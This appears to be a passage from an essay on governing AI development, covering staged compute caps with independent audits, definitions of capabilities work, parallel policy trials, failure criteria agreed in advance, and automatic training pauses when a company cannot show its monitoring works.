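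People can correct a decision only if they can reverse it, and they cannot reverse the release of a downloadable model. They can lift a limit on training, but that may not restore the earlier situation. Larsen and colleagues warn that companies would keep discovering better training methods that the limit barred them from using, so AI could advance very quickly if the limit ended or a company broke it. They would therefore also restrict the build-up of unused methods.

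Planners can also introduce a rule in stages. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose that companies first disclose how they use their computing power and let an independent auditor check the figures. Companies would then move much of that power from making AI more capable to other uses, such as safety research and serving customers. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15 per cent cap from January 2027 would delay an explosive acceleration in AI by a year, which governments could use to prepare something more durable. The first stage would show whether auditors can verify the figures before anyone's safety depends on them.

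A cap like this needs a definition of the work it covers. *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?* (Westover and Sheffield, 2026) proposes a draft that should still work if companies relabel what they do. Westover and Sheffield would rather include some harmless work than miss work that speeds up AI. Their draft is another attempt to correct a rule by argument. A trial period with no penalties would show how companies try to evade it.

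Running several versions in parallel restores some of the variety that a single plan removes. It is safest when one version's failure can't hurt everyone. For example, countries could try different rules for reporting incidents and copy the rules that uncovered the most problems. For more dangerous decisions, companies could all obey one strict limit while publishing several measures of each model. After a year, people could check which of perplexity, the capability index and the monitoring tests had given the earliest warning.

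Finally, planners should decide in advance what would count as failure, because supporters of a plan can explain away almost any result afterwards. For instance, developers might agree to replace a perplexity limit if models kept gaining ability more than half as fast as before. Ivanov's estimate suggests the limit could well fail that test. According to a technical report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, some developers already name in advance the abilities they would consider intolerable without safeguards, such as helping people with little training make biological weapons. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) recommends that outside evaluators check developers' specific safety claims and publish what they find.

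A criterion for failure does little good if the company that would lose money by stopping also decides whether the criterion has been met. Before the *Challenger* launch, the engineers had to persuade their managers to stop it. A plan could reverse this burden of proof by making training stop automatically whenever a company missed a deadline for showing that its monitoring worked. The managers would then have to persuade an outside evaluator that it was safe to start again.
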